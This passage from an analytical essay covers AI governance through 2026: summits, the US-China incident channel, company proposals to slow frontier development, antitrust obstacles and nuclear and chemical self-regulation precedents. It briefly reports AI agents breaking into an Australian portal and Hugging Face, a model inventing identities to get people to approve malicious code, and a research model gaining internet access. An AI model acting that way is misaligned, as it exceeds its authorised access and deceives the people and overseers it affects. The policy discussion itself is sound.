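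In January 2025, before the third summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The release shocked Washington. Like Sputnik, it made Americans fear a rival's progress, but it gave them no new reason to fear the technology itself.

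Two weeks later, at the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement did not include the thresholds promised in Seoul.

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. The American delegation still rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

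The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the warnings of catastrophe faded. This would be expected if ChatGPT had opened a policy window that then closed. But the United States also changed presidents and later hosts had other priorities, which would have had much the same effect.

### A treaty, a panel and a proposed world body

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first treaty on AI. Preparatory work on it began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The treaty requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

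The treaty has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt their national security work, and mostly leaves out research and development. Each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies in another way. The parties report to one another on what they have done, and there are no inspectors.

The Council of Europe's AI convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect three months after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Even if every country joined, the treaty would affect how governments use AI far more than how companies train it.

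The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. Under the resolution, the summary covers only non-military AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue is a forum for governments to discuss the panel's findings and has no power to make rules. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

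In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, President Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Such an organization could spread Chinese models and standards and help poorer countries build their own AI, but it could not limit most frontier development without the United States.

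### The shocks of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their systems. The American government responded with the voluntary testing scheme that Chesterman describes.

Several incidents followed involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. In July, AI agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code.

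In September, warnings from inside AI companies reached a much larger audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and its competitors of "gambling with our lives". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow down. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council.

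At first the United States and China each treated the warnings as a trick to help the other. Trump called fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese officials and state media described Amodei's appeal as fearmongering meant to keep America ahead. These accusations are hard to reconcile, but both fit a pattern from the crisis exercises, in which players who worried most about their rival read every event as a move in the race.

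On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Governments could therefore do most of what was needed domestically, without a treaty.

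US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more competitive view, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne. In terms of the two-state game, the attacks seem to have raised his estimate of the gain from staying ahead at least as much as his estimate of the shared danger.

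### From Geneva and Lima to Washington

In November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had adopted this policy for itself in 2022, so the main change was that China now affirmed it too.

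Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration, and attributes this mainly to how it was staffed. The Lima statement, by contrast, did not depend on further meetings. Neither government has disowned the statement or offered the other a way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In an analysis of the summit, Fudan University notes that diplomats and science officials had handled the earlier round, while the two sides' trade negotiators now coordinated AI. Those negotiators were a steadier channel because they met often and knew each other. With trade negotiators coordinating, the university expected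 the talks to lean towards trade questions, including export controls.

In September Bessent took the idea further. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Eleven days earlier, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, had reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Bessent evidently saw no contradiction between trying to win the race and wanting a warning if something went wrong.

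Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account. According to the White House version, quoted by ChinaTechNews, the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the text does not refer only to systems more capable than humans.

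The Chinese version is nearly the same. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it as the seventh of eight points, after tariffs and drug enforcement. It calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange "in November 2026", and refers to "AI incidents". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the term does not appear in the Chinese text.

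The shared omissions matter more than the trivial disagreement over a name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

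In June, an American company's agent broke into an Australian government system, which harmed neither China nor the United States. The incident might still have been worth reporting to China, whose companies were building similar agents. Neither text makes clear whether such an incident would qualify for reporting, and the line would not include Australia in any case.

Bessent gave a fuller description in a speech on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to a serious incident with its models. That is weaker than the legal duty to notify created by the convention that followed Chernobyl, even though that convention is vague.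 ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The Chinese list of outcomes also records a related but less noticed promise that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an autonomous weapon fires on the wrong ship, officers may need a military crisis line more than the one for AI incidents.

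### The Shenzhen understanding and the chip controls

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

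The broadest of these rules would require a person to take part each time a drone selected a target, while the narrowest would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. The United States could easily accept the narrowest rule, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

The Chinese account does not settle which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks so that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a session of the new dialogue. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day, does not mention AI. Liu,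 in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, had seen "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts of the May summit, but Xinhua's account of this meeting contains too little about military AI for a similar comparison.

The public understanding therefore rests largely on one American official's word. If both governments meant it, it would still be a real advance on Lima, because it would extend human control from nuclear weapons to conventional war. It would be much harder to verify, since an observer of a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

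EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted, however, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. In September, he had agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

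Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. China may still buy NVIDIA's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said China had ordered few as it tried to build its own.

These controls were the only government measure that autumn meant to slow frontier AI development, and they apply only to China. They could make a later agreement easier by giving Washington something to offer in negotiations. They could also persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators were saying this even before the September summit. Both governments have so far dealt with the problem by treating chips and safety as separate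 issues.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's 5 December report, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, under the heading of innovation that benefits everyone. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mostly as a setting for the two leaders. They have trade to settle first, since the tariff cuts they agreed in outline are unfinished and their trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

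### How the results compare

The table includes the EU's AI Act, although it is a law of an existing union rather than a new agreement between states.

| Result | Legally binding | How anyone checks it | Limits frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No checks | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | No checks | No; promised work on risk thresholds |
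| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, in the EU | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Requires developers to manage risk, but sets no ceiling |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Parties report to one another | No |
| US-China statement in Lima, 2024 | No | No checks | No; covers decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No checks | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | No duties on AI developers | Not applicable | No; non-military AI only |
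| China's proposal for a world AI body, 2025 | No; a proposal | Not applicable | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No checks | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | No checks | No |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No | No checks | No; covers military decisions |

The two binding agreements come from Europe, and China is party to neither. Every commitment that both the United States and China have accepted is voluntary, with no verification of compliance. This matches the record of other technologies, where rivals agreed most readily on emergency communication and on limiting weapons they did not much want.

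### Shocks, summits or trade talks?

The September agreement looks like a response to the warnings from AI company staff because it came so soon after them, and ChinaTechNews presents it that way. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) likewise reported on 14 September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

The September warnings can't have prompted the decision to hold a US-China dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, months before Coxon resigned. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited plans for officials to meet before Xi's visit and discuss the risks of frontier models.

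Mythos Preview is a better candidate, because it appeared about five weeks before the May summit and alarmed people in government. It may have helped put AI on the agenda, but it did not cause the summit, since Trump and Xi had already agreed on a visit to China when they met in South Korea in October 2025. Biden and Xi had also started the same kind of talks in 2023, without any comparable model to worry about. When the two countries' leaders meet, their officials look for things to announce, and a dialogue is among the easiest.

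The Chinese announcement in May mentions a dialogue but no incident channel. Bessent proposed the channel after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other people's systems, and during a public argument about whether companies could control their models. If those incidents had worried officials, one would expect them to propose a line for reporting such incidents. Nothing in Trump's own statements suggests that he had changed his mind about the danger, so the pressure from the incidents probably came through officials, companies and public opinion.

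Still, the channel became an agreement within a week because trade negotiators were already meeting and a state visit was days away. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations. The June and July break-ins had not led to a US-China agreement by themselves. The year of summits and trade talks probably produced the dialogue and would have done so without the shocks, which probably helped determine what the two sides added to it in September. This fits Chatham House's view that crises rarely create new pathways.

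Nobody outside the two governments can confirm this yet. Minutes or memoirs might show that American officials had planned an alert system since the spring, in which case the shocks would explain even less. They might also show that Mythos frightened the Chinese government more than Chinese officials admitted.

The link with trade also makes the channel fragile, because the same people run the AI talks and the tariff negotiations. If the truce lapses in January and they fall out over tariffs and stop meeting, this channel could disappear, as the Geneva channel did when its American staff changed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes more hopeful analysts, who thought the summit's new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

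### What believers and sceptics can take from the record

People who think binding rules must wait for a crisis can point out that four global summits, a UN process and three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 have produced no limit on frontier AI. Governments' efforts also rose and fell with their alarm. They met at Bletchley while ChatGPT was new, talked less about catastrophe in Paris and New Delhi, and discussed it again after the incidents and warnings of 2026. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

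Sceptics can answer that rivals have made progress without a disaster. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. By the end of 2026 they had added a dialogue, an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, a wider rule on military decisions. Within weeks, China went from dismissing the warnings to endorsing talks on AI risk. The Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty, which it began before most people had heard of large language models. Four years is also short compared with the thirteen that the Montreal Protocol took.

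People who think a durable agreement will come only after a crisis can call every shock so far too small, and could say the same about the next one, so they need to state in advance what would count as large enough. The autumn's cyberattacks should also trouble them, because Bessent used the attacks to argue for staying ahead of China. Sceptics have to explain why every step that both superpowers took required them to give up little. Small steps may build the trust needed for a large one, as Jervis suggested, or the governments may stop once further steps would require them to give up more.

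If governments agree to a binding limit on frontier models in Miami or in the talks that follow, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a crisis is necessary. Another dialogue would not be strong evidence, because Wilkinson and colleagues already accept that governments can coordinate in narrow fields without a crisis.

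## Whether AI companies can coordinate

A handful of companies build frontier AI, so in principle they could slow its development without a treaty. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk agreed. Since then Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company, OpenAI has paused some of its own training, and six companies have signed a safety accord at the White House. They have not announced a joint limit on how fast they develop stronger models, and American competition law may forbid one.

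### Why it is hard to slow down alone

A company that slows down while its rivals carry on can lose customers quickly, because many businesses can switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code. Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave, and investors who paid for data centres in the hope of fast growth may put their next billions elsewhere. Slowing down alone also barely reduces the danger, since the rivals are still racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to the companies, as theorists do to states.

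Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. He also notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months, but no laboratory did.

Company policies reflect the same worry about competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train stronger models until its safety measures were adequate, arguing that stopping would do little good if competitors went ahead.

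A joint agreement would ease this problem, and companies have the advantage of being few. Five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. If each party independently had a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five companies would keep it would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For all 193 states, the chance would be about 0.005%.

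But most states have no frontier developer, so an agreement could do without them. On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the United States and China would both keep a pact between the two of them, which is higher than the chance that all five companies would keep theirs. The companies' more important advantages are that their staff understand exactly what an agreement would limit, and that a chief executive can change a training schedule without Senate approval.

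### Early promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The companies' safety teams use it to warn each other about attacks on their models and to compare ways of testing the models. The forum does not set a pace of development for its members.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The first signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer.

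A month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found published frameworks from only 12 of the 20 companies. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Nobody could penalise Google or the eight companies that had missed the deadline. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so it could meet its commitments by setting them high.

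### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Pressure for stronger measures came partly from the companies' own staff. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several leading developers published a statement on "pacing" AI. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but were not yet asking any company to slow down.

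On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown itself should begin. He wrote that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

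Amodei does not want to halt training. He proposes that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
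- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, and Musk posted that "Dario is right".

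Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially at the leading company's suggestion. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader most, and the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan for the same reason. Amodei's motives matter less if someone else sets the limits, and by November he was asking for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, regulate the pace of frontier AI, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

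OpenAI has shown that a leading AI company can briefly pause some of its work. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

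OpenAI kept doing business during the second pause. On 29 September it launched new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Customers kept their existing models, and everyone could expect training to resume. An eleven-day pause to fix a fault is therefore poor evidence that a company could withstand falling a year behind.

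The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee oversees the other three layers. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Its four layers address how carefully companies develop models, not how fast.

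### Acting alone, in parallel or by agreement

OpenAI decided on its pauses alone. When Altman matched Anthropic's offer to evaluators, the two companies acted in parallel, each making its own choice. Acting jointly would mean each promising to hold back if the other did too. Only a joint promise gives a company some assurance, before it slows down, that the other will do the same, but this is also the form of coordination most likely to be illegal.

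Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

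The legal risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its developer and competitors pause work on similar models. The table lists the scheme's four versions and Felstead's view of the legal risk of each.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
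|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High | A court might condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Medium | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Little or none | A legislature has to pass it |

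The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that tested this would face years of litigation and possibly triple damages.

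### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

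The two positions can be reconciled because they apply to different kinds of coordination. Companies that compare test methods or warn each other about a security flaw are not limiting what they sell, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Altman is right that this work need not wait. But a promise to delay the next model would limit what they sell, so Amodei has good reason to want permission first.

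On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They want triple damages and a court order against the companies' alleged agreement to slow AI development. The alleged harm, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that subscribers would get less for their money if the models improved more slowly.

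The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The case looks weak. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not support a claim of conspiracy, and agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. Lehane's remark about joint work probably helps the plaintiffs most, though that depends on what the work was. Even a weak case can make company lawyers more cautious about the next meeting.

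The Trump administration has shown the companies little sympathy. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, head of one of the two federal antitrust agencies, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. The companies have since approached both Congress and regulators, and Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As of early December 2026, they have no exemption. An exemption is no easier to get in Europe, since the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

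Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

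Federal guidance would help with standards and shared testing, where companies mainly need reassurance. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because state governments and consumers could still sue, as consumers did in the September case. A law requiring every developer to pause at a given threshold would mostly remove the problem, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring. Such a law would also bind American developers who did not want to join, though Congress rather than the companies would then set the pace.

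### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Companies that do agree still have to make each other comply. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, it sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work, interview them and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, which puts peer pressure on the heads of badly run plants.

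Operators listened partly out of embarrassment, but insurance and regulation also gave them reasons to. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. If an accident at any plant exceeds the first layer of insurance, federal law makes every operator contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

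The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior managers were to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The commission was also tightening its own rules then, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone.

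After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989. It uses the same kind of peer review, and Chinese operators belong to it, so companies from rival states can inspect each other when they share a danger. But no worldwide regulator or insurer backs it. Its members included the owner of the Fukushima plant, and it made its reviews more frequent and more demanding only after the accident there.

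AI companies would find this hard to copy. Most American nuclear utilities had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they could let another utility's engineers visit their plants without losing customers to it. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal of money. This explains why Amodei proposes independent evaluators instead of visits by competitors.

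### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a similar idea without the penalties. Canadian producers had been working on safety principles before December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. They launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

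Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, with those expected from a plant of its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Members also tended to be dirtier than others in their industries when they joined, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than to be held to its standards.

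Later work partly confirms this. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar non-member plants. But in a separate paper they found that members had about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69%. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from ordinary pollution. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary standards may do a good deal to prevent embarrassing break-ins by agents but much less to reduce risks that fall mainly on other people.

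The White House accord includes outside auditors from the start, which the American Responsible Care programme did not require until the 2000s. But like Responsible Care, it sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

### Who could punish a company for cheating

Insurers have shown little interest in playing the role in AI that they play in nuclear power. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. AI companies could set up their own mutual insurer, as the nuclear utilities did, and Congress could make each developer pay part of the cost of the others' accidents. Each would then have a financial reason to care how carefully the others worked. The companies would still be unable to cover a catastrophe that cost more than they could pay together.

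Regulators are a more realistic source of pressure. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In the United States, Trump has told the companies to police themselves, so an American version of INPO would begin without a strong regulator behind it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors having the government set a maximum level of risk and independent assessors enforce it. It gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. Risk just under that limit would add up to about 11% in a year, and assessors have no agreed way to measure existential risk.

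Amodei has more confidence in pressure from recruits and customers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Large customers such as banks could similarly refuse to buy from developers that had failed an audit. But this pressure works only on practices that outsiders can see, so it would not prevent a secret training run. NVIDIA and the cloud companies could do more by cutting off computing power to a developer that cheats, although an agreement among them to do so might itself break antitrust law.

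### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would still leave out the Chinese developers that are catching up with them, and anyone who builds on open-weight models, whose weights the developer has released for others to download. Suppose the outsiders are *G* months behind and keep going at full speed, while the American companies slow to a fraction *s* of their former pace. The outsiders catch up after *t* months, where *t* = *G* + *st*, so

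***t* = *G*/(1 − *s*).**

If the leaders are six months ahead, the outsiders catch up in 12 months if the leaders halve their pace, and in six if they stop. In both cases the slowdown delays the frontier by (1 − *s*)*t* = *G*, or six months. The companies can choose how quickly to use up their lead, but they can't delay the frontier by more than that lead.

That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The outsiders would take longer if they relied on the leaders' ideas, as the follower does in Gan's model. Export controls on chips could also slow Chinese developers. Amodei wants to keep the controls, despite the suspicion they cause in Beijing.

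No agreement can reduce the capabilities already available through open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers of these models could still agree not to release stronger ones. Zhipu's signature in Seoul suggests that Chinese companies may accept common safety standards, but a promise to slow down would probably need Beijing's approval. Felstead notes that Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

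## Preparing for a crisis, or acting before one

A government that accepts the argument still has to decide what to do before the crisis comes. Leicht thinks it should prepare, as do Wilkinson and colleagues, because leaders in an emergency have no time to design rules from scratch. Others want governments to put their effort into an agreement now.

### Agreements written in advance

An off-the-shelf agreement is a treaty text or procedure drafted early so that governments can adopt it quickly when a policy window opens. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, states should settle its core in advance, including what it covers, the main obligations and roughly how to enforce them. They also recommend putting the rest in separate modules, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis, and using existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

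Agreeing on the core terms in advance is hard, because states that had agreed on obligations and enforcement would already have overcome most of the deadlock. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore propose letting governments support a draft without committing to it, and postponing disputes over enforcement, costs and sovereignty. That makes drafting easier but leaves the hardest questions for the crisis itself, when leaders have the least time.

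Leicht avoids the problem by aiming lower. Experts would write many short proposals, each for one kind of trigger and in the language of the officials who would handle it, and keep them "in the drawer". Leaders at a "2am top-level crisis meeting" could then take one useful clause and ignore the rest. Experts can write these proposals without a rival's consent. Leicht admits that the proposals would look incomplete, and that many people would complain that the danger they feared most was missing. Such narrow proposals might well lead to rules on one kind of misuse but never to a limit on frontier training.

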